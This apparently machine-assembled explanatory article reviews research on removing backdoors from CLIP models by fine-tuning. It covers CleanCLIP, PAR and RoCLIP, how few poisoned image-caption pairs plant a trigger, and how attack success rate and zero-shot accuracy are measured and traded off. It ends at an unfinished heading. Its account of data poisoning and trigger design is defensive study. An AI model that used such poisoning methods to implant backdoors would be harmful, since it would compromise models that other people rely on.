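# Trade-off between backdoor removal and zero-shot accuracy when cleaning CLIP models by fine-tuning

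## CLIP, backdoors and cleaning by fine-tuning

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a type of neural network that measures how well a text fits an image. OpenAI introduced it in 2021 and published trained weights, which anyone can download and build on. Like other networks trained on web data, a CLIP model can carry a backdoor. This means it has learned to give an output chosen by an attacker whenever an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other images.

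A user who suspects a backdoor can try to clean the model by fine-tuning it, that is, training it a little longer, on a small set of image-caption pairs known to be sound. Fine-tuning strong enough to remove the backdoor tends to reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary images too. On some models and triggers, fine-tuning reduces accuracy without removing the backdoor. Both effects depend on a few settings, which the user has to choose without knowing what the backdoor is.

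### The model and its loss

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP's image encoder (a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, or a Vision Transformer such as ViT-B/32) turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, and its text encoder turns a caption into an embedding with the same number of dimensions. CLIP scales all embeddings to length 1, so the inner product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Because image and text embeddings share one space, the model can compare any image with any text.

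The training data say only which caption came with which image. From a batch of $N$ pairs one can form $N^2$ pairings, of which $N$ are real. The multimodal loss rewards high similarity for the real ones and low similarity for the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

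Here $I_j$ is the embedding of image $j$ and $T_k$ is the embedding of caption $k$. The first sum measures how well the model picks the right caption for each image, and the second how well it picks the right image for each caption. The temperature $\tau$, which the model learns along with its weights, controls how sensitive the loss is to small differences in similarity.

Suppose a batch contains a photo of a dog and a photo of a car, each with its caption. Each photo has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other, and $\tau$ is 0.07, the value Radford and colleagues started with. Dividing the similarities by $\tau$ increases the gap between them from 0.2 to about 2.9, which gives the right caption a probability of about 0.946. By symmetry, all four terms of the formula are equal, so the loss is $-\log 0.946$, or about 0.056. If all the similarities were equal, each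 caption would have a probability of 0.5 and the loss would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by moving matching embeddings closer together and mismatched ones further apart. The original training run used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had 32,767 wrong captions to be separated from.

A trained CLIP model can classify images "zero-shot", meaning into categories for which it has had no labelled training examples. The user writes each class name into a caption such as "A photo of a dog.", embeds all the captions, and assigns the image to the class whose caption is most similar. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% this way on ImageNet-1K, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. Using the "A photo of a" template instead of bare class names added 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5. Clean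 accuracy, which a defender wants to preserve, is this zero-shot accuracy on images without a trigger.

Retrieval uses the same similarities to rank a pool of captions for a given image. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) test whether a correct caption ranks in the top five, using 5,000 items from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

In both uses, the classifier is a set of text embeddings, so a defender has no separate output layer to replace while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Accuracy depends entirely on how well the image and text encoders are aligned. Any fine-tuning that shifts one encoder relative to the other can therefore reduce accuracy on every class at once.

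### How a few pairs plant a backdoor

The loss doesn't depend on whether a caption is true. If an attacker adds images that carry a trigger, each with a caption about bananas, the loss falls when the embeddings of those images and captions move closer together, just as it does for correctly captioned images.

Training on poisoned image-caption pairs can bring their embeddings together by moving those of the captions, the images, or both, as Carlini and Terzis (2021) point out in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, the first study of such attacks on CLIP-style models. The attack works only if the image encoder changes. This is more likely when the poisoned captions all differ in wording, because adjusting one response in the image encoder is simpler than moving every caption's embedding. The poisoned images also differ in everything but the trigger, so the trigger is the only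 visual feature that reliably goes with the target.

The effect of poisoning is visible in the embeddings. In a model that Carlini and Terzis had poisoned, two unrelated images with the trigger had an average similarity of 0.78, against about 0.1 for unrelated images without it. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) compared 500 ImageNet photos with copies that carried a trigger. The cosine similarity between photo and copy was about 0.8 (converted from the distances in the paper) in a model trained on clean data and about 0.19 in the poisoned model, where the copies formed a separate cluster. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which proposed the RoCLIP defence, describes the same drift. Clean pairs from one category pull in similar directions during training, and poisoned images move away from their true category.

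Very few poisoned pairs are enough to implant a backdoor in CLIP. Bansal and colleagues trained models on Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a public set of about 3 million captioned web images, with different numbers of poisoned pairs. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's target. ASR was 95.26% with 75 poisoned pairs (0.0025% of the data), 98.1% with 300, and 99.94% with 1,500. Carlini and Terzis reached only about 50% with 300 pairs in the same dataset, but the two results are hard to compare because they trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 1,024, while Bansal and colleagues trained for 64 epochs in batches of 128.

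A larger dataset doesn't weaken the backdoor much either. When Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and increased the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, the strength of the backdoor hardly changed. With 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor weakened only after the dataset passed a million. The number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share of the dataset, so a large dataset may not be enough to protect a model.

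None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a clean one, so a defender who runs the usual benchmarks will see no sign of the backdoor.

### The triggers used in the experiments

The cleaning experiments use a small stock of triggers, most with names from earlier attacks on ordinary image classifiers:

- BadNet: a small, visible patch of random noise.
- Blended: a faint layer of noise over the whole image.
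- WaNet: a slight warping of the image, with no added pattern.
- Label-consistent: a patch like BadNet's, but on images whose captions already mention the target, so that the pair looks correct to a human reader.
- Structured patterns: regular shapes in place of noise, which Singh and colleagues introduced as BadNet-Stripes, Blended-Stripes, Blended-Triangles and Blended-Text (a watermark).
- BadCLIP: a patch that Liang, Zhu and colleagues, in *BadCLIP*, optimised so that the model places marked images near the target even before any poisoning.

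In the models that Bansal and colleagues trained on poisoned data, BadNet, Blended and WaNet all reached an attack success rate (ASR) above 99%, while the label-consistent attack reached only 83.58%. BadCLIP is harder to carry out because the attacker needs access to the model to compute the trigger. With this trigger, poisoning should change the weights less and so leave less for cleaning to undo.

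### What the defender has to work with

The defender has typically downloaded a checkpoint, a saved set of weights, from a source that may not be trustworthy. Bansal and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker takes OpenAI's public weights, adds a backdoor and puts the result back on the web. The backdoor could also have come from poisoned web pages in the model's original training data, without its developer noticing.

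The defender has the model's weights, so they can run the model and train it further. They also have some image-caption pairs that they assume are free of poison. In their main experiments, Bansal and colleagues used 100,000 such pairs and Singh and colleagues used 250,000, which is 1/1,600 of the number OpenAI used to train CLIP. Even the researchers assume the pairs are clean without proving it. Bansal and colleagues, for example, write that they treat their copy of CC3M, downloaded in January 2022, as clean. The defender doesn't know the trigger or the target caption, doesn't have the original training data, and may not even know that there is a backdoor.

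Training a new model from scratch would avoid the old weights, but few can afford it. The largest ResNet version of CLIP took Radford and colleagues 18 days to train on 592 V100 GPUs, or about 256,000 GPU-hours. Singh and colleagues estimate that cleaning by fine-tuning costs 100 to 1,000 times less than training from scratch.

Apart from its cost, retraining helps only if the new data are free of poison, and finding a few hundred bad pairs among millions is hard. Bansal and colleagues tried a version of Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method that flags suspicious examples and trains the model against them. It found 64.66% of the 1,500 BadNet pairs, but a backdoor needs so few pairs that the roughly 530 left were enough to give the resulting model an ASR of 99.89%. The method found only three of the 1,500 label-consistent pairs. Fine-tuning the existing model on a small, trusted dataset therefore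 seems like the sensible option.

### The CleanCLIP objective

The simplest form of cleaning is to continue training with the multimodal loss on trusted pairs. Bansal and colleagues tested this on their BadNet model, and the attack success rate fell only from 99.94% to 99.8%, because the trusted pairs contain no trigger and so the loss never penalizes the model's response to it.

Their method, CleanCLIP, adds a second loss:

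$$\text{total loss} = \lambda_1 \times \text{multimodal loss} + \lambda_2 \times \text{self-supervised loss}$$

The self-supervised loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$ has the same contrastive form as the multimodal one but stays within a single modality. Writing $\tilde I_j$ and $\tilde T_j$ for the embeddings of altered copies of image $j$ and caption $j$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

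In the two-pair example, the dog photo should now be close to a distorted version of itself and far from a distorted car photo. Likewise, the dog caption should be close to a reworded version of itself and far from a reworded car caption. AutoAugment, a collection of strong image alterations, distorts the images, and EDA, which makes small changes to wording, alters the captions.

The self-supervised term is meant to remove the backdoor. This kind of backdoor links something in the image to something in the text, and Bansal and colleagues reason that the link should weaken if each encoder relearns its own modality without reference to the other. The multimodal term is meant to keep the encoders aligned during this process, because zero-shot accuracy depends on that alignment. Their experiment with each term alone supports this reasoning. On the BadNet model, which began with a clean accuracy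 of 19.06%, the self-supervised loss alone cut ASR to 0.9% but also cut clean accuracy by about a third, to 13.05%. With both terms at equal weight, clean accuracy was 18.10%, close to its original level, but ASR was 10.46%.

The self-supervised loss also acts on the backdoor only indirectly, because it is computed on images without the trigger. It changes the image encoder's features in general, which may or may not weaken the response to the trigger. It is therefore unlikely to work equally well on every trigger.

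### The settings

Running CleanCLIP requires choosing at least the learning rate and its schedule, the number of epochs, and the loss weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

The learning rate sets the size of each update to the weights. By default, Bansal and colleagues start at 0.00001 after a short warm-up and lower the rate towards zero along half a cosine wave. They train for 10 epochs on 100,000 pairs in batches of 64, which makes about 15,600 steps. The rate, schedule and number of epochs together limit how far the weights can move from their poisoned values. Because those weights store both the backdoor and everything else the model has learned, small changes may leave the backdoor in place, while larger changes that damage it can also damage the rest of what the model has learned.

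The loss weights influence the direction in which fine-tuning moves the model. The default is $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$. In practice only their ratio matters, because AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, largely cancels out changes in the overall scale of the loss. Bansal and colleagues therefore hold $\lambda_1$ at 1 and vary $\lambda_2$. PAR (Perturb and Recover), another cleaning method, by Singh and colleagues, drops the self-supervised term and pushes the embeddings away from those of the poisoned model, up to a threshold that the user must choose.

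The defaults are a weaker recommendation than they look, because the learning rate varies 500-fold within the CleanCLIP paper itself. It is 1e-5 in the main experiments, 1e-6 for cleaning a poisoned version of OpenAI's model, and 5e-4 when the trusted pairs come from a different dataset, where $\lambda_2$ also rises to 8. The researchers could check the ASR after each attempt, but a defender has no trigger to test with and could not do the same.

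### Two kinds of poisoned test model

To study cleaning, researchers first need poisoned models, and they make them in two ways. The later results depend a good deal on which.

One way to get a backdoored model is to train it from scratch on data that include the poison. For an academic group, that means training on a few million pairs, and the resulting models are weak. The models that Bansal and colleagues trained on CC3M had clean accuracies of roughly 17 to 20%, depending on the trigger and the training method. Verma et al. (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-Training Objective*, use sets of 3 and 6 million pairs. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (November 2025) still trains a ResNet-50 model on CC3M and gives limited computing power as the reason.

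The other way is to fine-tune OpenAI's finished model on a partly poisoned set. Bansal and colleagues did this with 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. Clean accuracy fell from 59.6% to 58.4%, and ASR rose from zero to 94.6%. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) uses the same numbers of pairs on two Vision Transformer versions of CLIP. All the main test models of Singh and colleagues were made this way, and their clean accuracies are between about 57% and 60%. Most of their backdoors are strong, but the ordinary Blended trigger reached an ASR of only 50.9% on ViT-B/32, so a low ASR after cleaning is less impressive in that case.

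Losing one point of accuracy is a larger relative loss for the models trained from scratch, because their accuracy is lower to begin with. CleanCLIP reduced the accuracy of the BadNet model trained from scratch from 19.06% to 18.10%, a relative loss of 5%. The poisoned OpenAI model lost more points, falling from 58.4% to 57%, but its relative loss was only 2.4%. The backdoors also formed differently. A model trained from scratch learns the backdoor together with all its other features, over dozens of epochs, while fine-tuning adds it to a model that already works, although with a larger share of poisoned data (0.3 to 0.5%, against 0.05% for 1,500 pairs in 3 million). Comparing the two groups can't show which kind of backdoor is harder to remove, since the strength of the model, the share of poison and the length of training all change at once.

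## How removal and accuracy loss are measured

Researchers judge a cleaned model by its attack success rate (ASR) and its clean accuracy. They don't always calculate these numbers in the same way, and they differ even more over which model to compare the result with and how low the ASR must be for the backdoor to count as removed.

### Attack success rate

To measure ASR, researchers add the trigger to a set $S$ of test images and count how often the model assigns them to the attacker's target class $y'$:

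$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x\circ t)=y'\right]$$

Here $x\circ t$ is image $x$ with the trigger $t$ added, and $f$ is the class the model predicts. The bracket equals 1 if the prediction is the target and 0 otherwise. In most of the CLIP experiments, $S$ comes from the ImageNet-1K validation set and the target is "banana".

Bansal and colleagues exclude photos of real bananas from $S$. Verma and colleagues use every validation image, and the definition that Singh and colleagues give makes no exception for bananas. Excluding them is more accurate, because correctly labelling a banana is not a successful attack. On ImageNet, including them can raise ASR by at most 0.1 points, because only 50 of the 50,000 validation images belong to the banana class. The 0.1% ASR that Singh and colleagues report for PAR on Blended-Stripes may therefore come entirely from correctly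 labelled bananas. On a benchmark with ten equally sized classes, the same choice could shift ASR by up to 10 points.

Testing a patch trigger also requires choosing where to put the patch. Carlini and Terzis distinguish a "consistent" setting, where the patch is always in the upper left corner, from a "random" one, where it can be anywhere. Bansal et al., Verma et al. and Singh et al. all use random positions for BadNet. Their ASR is therefore an average over positions, and an attacker who knows which position works best might do better. An ASR measured with the patch in one fixed corner applies only to that corner, so it isn't directly comparable to an average over random positions. Blended and WaNet alter the whole image, so they don't require a choice of position.

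For retrieval, Singh and colleagues count an attack as successful if the target appears in any of the top five captions. This criterion is easier for the attacker to meet than the one for classification, where the target has to come first.

A model with a low attack success rate (ASR) can still get triggered images wrong, because ASR counts only the answers that match the attacker's target. Singh and colleagues used PAR to clean a model backdoored with WaNet, whose trigger warps the image, and got an ASR of 0.0% on ImageNet. On COCO, the same model ranked a correct caption first for 45.3% of ordinary images but only 24.7% of images with the trigger. Some of that gap may come from the warping, which could also confuse a model that never had a backdoor.

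The trigger can also still change a model's embeddings when ASR is low. Bansal and colleagues compared photos with copies that carried the Blended trigger, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.72 after CleanCLIP (converted from their distances). They also fine-tuned the poisoned image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photos, which reduced ASR to 0%, lower than after CleanCLIP, but the trigger moved the embeddings further, with a similarity of about 0.65.

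### Clean accuracy and its starting point

Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly, depends on the captions used to represent the classes. Verma et al. average the embeddings of 80 templates per class, while Bansal et al. explain the method with a single caption, such as "a photo of a tench fish". In OpenAI's tests, averaging 80 templates added 3.5 points, more than many of the differences between cleaning methods. On the ordinary BadNet trigger, for example, Singh et al. measured a clean accuracy of 53.0% after CleanCLIP and 53.3% after PAR. Singh et al. and Bansal et al. both report 59.6% for OpenAI's unmodified ResNet-50, so their results are probably comparable.

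Some figures reported as "clean accuracy" don't measure zero-shot accuracy. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the BadNet model on labelled ImageNet photos, its clean accuracy rose from 19.06% to 40.86%. The higher figure comes from a classifier trained on the test categories, so it isn't evidence that cleaning improved the model's zero-shot ability.

The measured loss also depends on whether the baseline is the model before or after poisoning. Bansal and colleagues use the accuracy before poisoning when they report that CleanCLIP reduced the OpenAI model's accuracy from 59.6% to 57%, a loss of 2.6 points. The poisoned model had an accuracy of 58.4%, so cleaning itself lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Singh and colleagues use the poisoned model as the baseline in their main comparison, where PAR lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on BadNet (from 57.5% to 53.3%). The loss would be 6.3 points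 if measured from the original model.

Accuracy loss from cleaning is better measured against the poisoned model, because that is the model the defender has. Comparison with the original model is useful to someone who could download OpenAI's weights instead and wants to know how much worse the cleaned model is.

### The trade-off frontier

With two measures, one cleaned model is clearly better than another only if it has both lower ASR and higher clean accuracy. The trade-off frontier is the set of tested models that no other tested model beats on both. The BadNet results of Bansal and colleagues make a small example:

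| Loss used for cleaning | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 19.06% | 99.94% | – |
| Multimodal loss alone | 18.49% | 99.8% | 0.57 points |
| Both losses (CleanCLIP) | 18.10% | 10.46% | 0.96 points |
| Self-supervised loss alone | 13.05% | 0.9% | 6.01 points |

Accuracy and ASR both fall from each row to the next, so no model beats another on both measures and all four are on the frontier, but some are much more attractive than others. Adding the self-supervised loss to the multimodal one lowers accuracy by 0.39 points and ASR by 89 points. Then dropping the multimodal loss lowers accuracy by another 5.05 points and ASR by less than 10. The first change removes about 229 points of ASR per point of accuracy lost, and the second removes about 2.

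Being on the frontier is a weak recommendation. Cleaning with the multimodal loss alone gives up 0.57 points of accuracy for 0.14 points of ASR, which is a bad bargain even though no other model strictly beats it. On the other three triggers it isn't on the frontier at all. CleanCLIP has both higher accuracy and lower ASR there:

| Trigger | Multimodal loss alone (accuracy / ASR) | Both losses (accuracy / ASR) |
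|---|---|---|
| Blended | 17.83% / 99.0% | 18.14% / 9.8% |
| WaNet | 17.87% / 98.0% | 18.69% / 0.1% |
| Label-consistent | 18.43% / 70.12% | 18.99% / 11.08% |

Fine-tuning with the self-supervised loss alone stays on the frontier for WaNet because it lowers ASR from 0.1% to 0.02%, a difference of about 40 images in 50,000. It also lowers accuracy by 5.9 points.

Small gaps between models may also be due to chance. Singh and colleagues repeated PAR three times on each of three triggers. The standard deviation of clean accuracy was between 0.2 and 0.6 points, so a difference of 0.39 points between two single runs is weak evidence of a real difference. ASR was very stable on Blended-Stripes (0.1% ± 0.1) but not on BadNet-Stripes (42.4% ± 6.1). Singh and colleagues call this variation marginal, which is fair when comparing PAR with CleanCLIP's 62.3% but not when ranking two settings a few points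 apart. Bansal and colleagues list two ASRs, 9.8% and 7.2%, for what appears to be the same CleanCLIP model on Blended. The 89-point drop on BadNet is far too large for such variation to explain.

### Percentage points and relative loss

Papers state accuracy losses either in percentage points or as a share of the accuracy the model had before:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{accuracy before}-\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

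The loss in percentage points and the loss relative to starting accuracy are fairly close for strong models but far apart for weak ones. One model that Verma et al. trained from scratch fell from 23.86% to 13.05%, a loss of 10.8 points, or 45% of its original accuracy. They also cleaned a poisoned version of OpenAI's model, which started at about 60% and lost about 10 points, or 17% of its original accuracy.

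When a model's accuracy is already low, a serious loss can look small in percentage points. Bansal and colleagues reported a "minor decline of 3%" in clean accuracy after cleaning their models with captioned images from other datasets (COCO and SBU Captions). The average fell from 18.88% to about 15.1%, a loss of nearly 4 points, or a fifth of the models' accuracy. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* reports results for an even weaker model. Retraining it with RoCLIP reduced ASR from 78% to 0%, but accuracy also fell from 9.60% to 6.63%, a loss of about 3 points, or 31% of the model's original accuracy.

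Both measures are needed. The drop in percentage points shows how many more images in a hundred the model will get wrong, which is what a user notices. Relative loss gives a better idea of how much of the model's ability survived, and it makes results from weak academic models easier to compare with results from OpenAI's. However, a strong model cleaned the same way might not lose the same share.

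### When a model counts as clean

Verma et al. consider a model cleaned if its ASR is 5% or lower, and they report the most accurate model that meets this condition. By this standard, CleanCLIP with its default settings fails on BadNet (10.46% in the results above), while the self-supervised loss alone passes (0.9%) even though it reduced the model's accuracy by almost a third. CleanCLIP's default settings also fail on Blended and label-consistent triggers and pass only on WaNet.

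The ASR cut-off also affects how much accuracy cleaning seems to sacrifice. With a 15% cut-off, CleanCLIP would succeed against all four triggers, and removing the BadNet backdoor would lower accuracy by 0.96 points. With a 5% cut-off, only one of the four BadNet models would qualify, and it lost 6.01 points. A model that guessed at random among 1,000 classes would have an ASR of about 0.1% and meet either cut-off, so an ASR cut-off makes sense only alongside an accuracy requirement. Verma et al. therefore call cleaning successful only if the model also keeps roughly its original accuracy.

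Other papers set different limits. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a defence for CLIP models that users have adapted to a task by prompt tuning, defines success as an ASR below 10% with accuracy within 1% of the original. One of its successes, which cut ASR from 98.48% to 7.61%, would fail the 5% rule. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which studies language models, requires an ASR below 10%, accuracy within 5 points, and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) within 5%. One method in that study passed on 15 of 17 models without the perplexity condition and on only 9 with it. All these limits are conventions and do not mark the point at which a backdoor stops being dangerous.

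How dangerous a remaining ASR is depends on how often the attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At an ASR of 10.46%, an attacker needs seven attempts to have a better than even chance of at least one success. At 5% the attacker needs 14 attempts, and at 0.9% needs 77. An attacker who wants to get any one of many images past an automatic filter may have thousands of attempts, so a limit of 5% would offer little protection.

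Real attempts aren't independent, however. The trigger may work every time on some images and never on others, in which case repeating the attack on an image where it failed gains nothing. An attacker who can choose the image has a much better chance of success, especially if they can test candidates on a copy of the cleaned model first. Researchers report ASR as an average over images, which fits an attacker who gets one attempt on an image they didn't choose. Bansal and colleagues measured an ASR of 0% on OpenAI's model before poisoning, so even a few per cent after cleaning is a sign that part of the backdoor remains.

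### Selection with a known trigger

Plotting the frontier between backdoor removal and zero-shot accuracy requires the attack success rate (ASR) of every candidate model, and measuring ASR requires the trigger. Researchers have the trigger because they planted the backdoor themselves. Selection with a known trigger means using it to choose the best cleaned model. A defender usually can't do this because they don't know the trigger.

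Verma et al. cleaned each model with 8 to 14 different learning rates for 20 epochs and measured ASR and accuracy after every epoch. Counting the model after each epoch as a candidate gives 160 to 280 candidates for each combination of model and cleaning loss, from which they similarly pick the most accurate one with an ASR of at most 5%. Some of these candidates will look good partly by luck, and they use the same validation images to choose the model and to report its score.

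Singh and colleagues relied less on the known trigger. They chose settings for CleanCLIP, RoCLIP and PAR on a ResNet-50 model with the BadNet-Stripes backdoor, then reused them for the other triggers and for ViT-B/32. Their BadNet-Stripes results on ResNet-50 therefore depend on knowing the trigger, while most of the others show how well settings chosen on one backdoor work on another. These other results are closer to what a defender faces, although the researchers still knew that the model had a backdoor.

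Reported results for a defence also depend on the settings each team chooses. *InverTune* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, ran PAR on 500,000 pairs instead of 250,000, found that the original settings didn't reproduce the published performance, and cut the starting learning rate to a tenth. CleanCLIP's results on BadCLIP also vary. Singh and colleagues got an ASR of 40.1% with the settings they had chosen on BadNet-Stripes, while the BadCLIP paper had reported 89.6% with its own settings, at nearly the same accuracy.

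A defender who doesn't have the trigger can measure only the accuracies of the four BadNet models, which are 19.06%, 18.49%, 18.10% and 13.05%. The uncleaned model has the highest accuracy. The models at 18.49% and 18.10% are almost equally accurate, although one still has its backdoor nearly intact and the other has lost most of it. Verma et al. point out that a defender who can't measure attack success rate (ASR) also doesn't know when to stop cleaning.

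A frontier measured using the trigger shows the best trade-offs attainable with the settings tested. A defender who runs the same search without the trigger may end up with a model far from that frontier. If researchers who know the trigger can't find a setting that removes the backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy, a defender restricted to the same settings can't find one either. If the researchers do find one, the defender still needs a way to recognise it without the trigger.

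## The weight of the self-supervised loss

With $\lambda_1$ fixed at 1, the balance between CleanCLIP's two losses depends only on $\lambda_2$, the weight of the self-supervised loss. Early experiments suggested that a higher $\lambda_2$ removes more of the backdoor while barely lowering accuracy. Later experiments with a different trigger found that a higher $\lambda_2$ lowers accuracy and leaves the backdoor in place.

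### Why the two losses pull apart

Fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. For the embedding of image $j$, the first half of the multimodal loss pulls in the direction

$$T_j-\sum_{k}p_{jk}\,T_k$$

where $p_{jk}$ is the probability that the model currently gives to caption $k$ for image $j$. (The second half adds a term of the same kind.) The image moves towards its own caption and away from any captions that the model confuses with it. In the earlier example with a dog photo and a car photo, the right caption already had a probability of 0.946. The pull is then 0.054 times the difference between the two captions, about a ninth of what it would be if the model were guessing.

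A trained model already matches most of its trusted image-text pairs fairly well, so the contrastive loss on those pairs has little left to correct. This is especially true in the main experiments of Bansal and colleagues, who took their trusted pairs from the dataset they had used to train the model. Because trusted images almost never contain anything like the trigger, the false association survives along with the true ones.

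In the self-supervised loss, altered images take the place of captions:

$$\tilde I_j-\sum_{k}\tilde p_{jk}\,\tilde I_k$$

This expression contains no captions, so nothing in it keeps the image encoder aligned with the text encoder. Applying the same rotation $R$ to every image embedding leaves the self-supervised loss unchanged, because $\langle RI_j,R\tilde I_k\rangle=\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle$. But $\langle RI_j,T_k\rangle$, the similarity that zero-shot classification relies on, can be completely different from $\langle I_j,T_k\rangle$. Real fine-tuning changes the embeddings in more complicated ways than a rotation, but if those changes damage the alignment, the self-supervised loss won't repair it.

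The attack success rate (ASR) can therefore fall for two different reasons. The first is that images and text become misaligned, so images with the trigger are no longer embedded near captions about bananas, but dog photos are no longer embedded near captions about dogs either. Bansal and colleagues argue that this explains the results of the self-supervised loss alone, because the model forgot the alignment between images and text and, with it, the false association. The second reason is that the image encoder stops responding to the trigger, so a photo with the trigger gets nearly the same embedding as the original photo. Only the second change removes the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy.

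With both losses, the encoder seems to respond less to the Blended trigger, since photos and their triggered copies ended up almost as similar to each other as in a model that never had the backdoor.

The same two losses gave much less protection when Bansal and colleagues used them to train a model from scratch on poisoned data. ASR was still 88% to 99% on three of the four triggers. The poisoned pairs kept reinforcing the false association during that training, whereas the data used for cleaning contains no such pairs.

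### The first sweep over the weight

Setting $\lambda_2$ to 0 leaves only the multimodal loss, and very high values come close to using the self-supervised loss alone. In practice, only the ratio of the two weights matters, so raising $\lambda_2$ from 1 to 8 mainly reduces the multimodal loss's share of the total weight, from a half to a ninth.

Bansal and colleagues tried weights of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a model they had trained from scratch with the Blended trigger, with all other settings at their defaults. ASR fell with each increase, while clean accuracy hardly changed. They concluded that a defender with little trusted data could remove more of the backdoor by giving the self-supervised loss more weight, without losing accuracy. The view that a higher weight barely reduces accuracy goes back to this 2023 experiment.

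Before fine-tuning, the poisoned model had a clean accuracy of 18.33% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.45%.

| Loss used on the Blended model | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal loss alone ($\lambda_2=0$) | 17.83% | 99.0% |
| Both losses ($\lambda_2=1$) | 18.14% | 9.8% |
| Self-supervised loss alone | 11.09% | 0.5% |

Most of the backdoor removal happens as the weight rises from 0 to 1. Raising it further could lower ASR by at most another 10 points. Accuracy must fall at some weight above 8, because it is 7 points lower without the multimodal loss. The sweep stopped before that point, so it doesn't show how high the weight can go before accuracy falls.

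Raising the weight also helped only slightly against BadNet. With 1,500 poisoned pairs in 3 million, the ASR after CleanCLIP was 10.46% at $\lambda_2=1$ and 7.7% at $\lambda_2=8$.

The largest gain was on a more heavily poisoned model. Bansal and colleagues trained it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them with the BadNet trigger, six times the usual share. CleanCLIP left this model with an ASR of 24.66%. Raising $\lambda_2$ to 8 reduced that to 14% without lowering clean accuracy, but 14% is still well above the 5% that Verma et al. allow.

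The weight may not have caused this improvement, however. Bansal and colleagues give $\lambda_2=1$ for the 24.66% result, but also write that they reused the settings of their previous experiment, in which $\lambda_2$ was 8. In the same set of results, the model trained on 3 million pairs has an ASR of 7.7%, which matches their figure for $\lambda_2=8$ and not the 10.46% they got with $\lambda_2=1$. If the 24.66% also comes from a run with $\lambda_2=8$, something else must have caused the fall to 14%.

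The larger accuracy losses with trusted pairs from COCO and SBU Captions also came from runs with $\lambda_2=8$. But the learning rate and dataset changed at the same time, so those runs don't isolate the weight's effect.

### A striped patch

Singh and colleagues repeated the sweep on their BadNet-Stripes trigger, which CleanCLIP handles badly. The trigger is a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, like BadNet's, but filled with brightly coloured stripes one pixel wide. They added the backdoor by fine-tuning OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, which then had a clean accuracy of 57.6% and an ASR of 99.8%. CleanCLIP with $\lambda_2=1$ lowered these to 53.0% and 62.3%.

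They then raised $\lambda_2$ as high as 1,000. Clean accuracy fell, but ASR stayed more or less constant. They argue that if the self-supervised loss were removing the backdoor, ASR should have started to fall at some point as the loss's weight increased.

At $\lambda_2=1{,}000$, the multimodal loss has only about 0.1% of the total weight, so CleanCLIP is close to using the self-supervised loss alone. On the models that Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch, the self-supervised loss alone reduced ASR to below 1% on all four triggers. Accuracy fell in both sets of experiments, but the backdoor remained in those with $\lambda_2=1{,}000$.

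The difference could come from the stripes, but the experiments differ in other ways too. Singh and colleagues used a much stronger model, and its backdoor came from later fine-tuning. They also trained for only about 4,900 steps at a peak learning rate of 2e-5, compared with about 15,600 at 1e-5. If each step moves the weights by an amount proportional to the learning rate, their model could move only about 60% as far from its starting point. A shorter run may cause enough misalignment to lower accuracy without breaking a strong association between the trigger and the target.

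Singh and colleagues conclude more broadly that CleanCLIP "does not clean due to its loss". In their view, it works only when a high learning rate moves the weights far enough from their poisoned values, and the self-supervised loss contributes nothing. Their sweep supports this for the striped patch, but the conclusion doesn't hold for every trigger. Bansal and colleagues kept the learning rate, number of epochs and data the same on their BadNet model, and adding the self-supervised loss still removed most of the backdoor, so the learning rate can't explain the difference.

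### Do the image alterations have to resemble the trigger?

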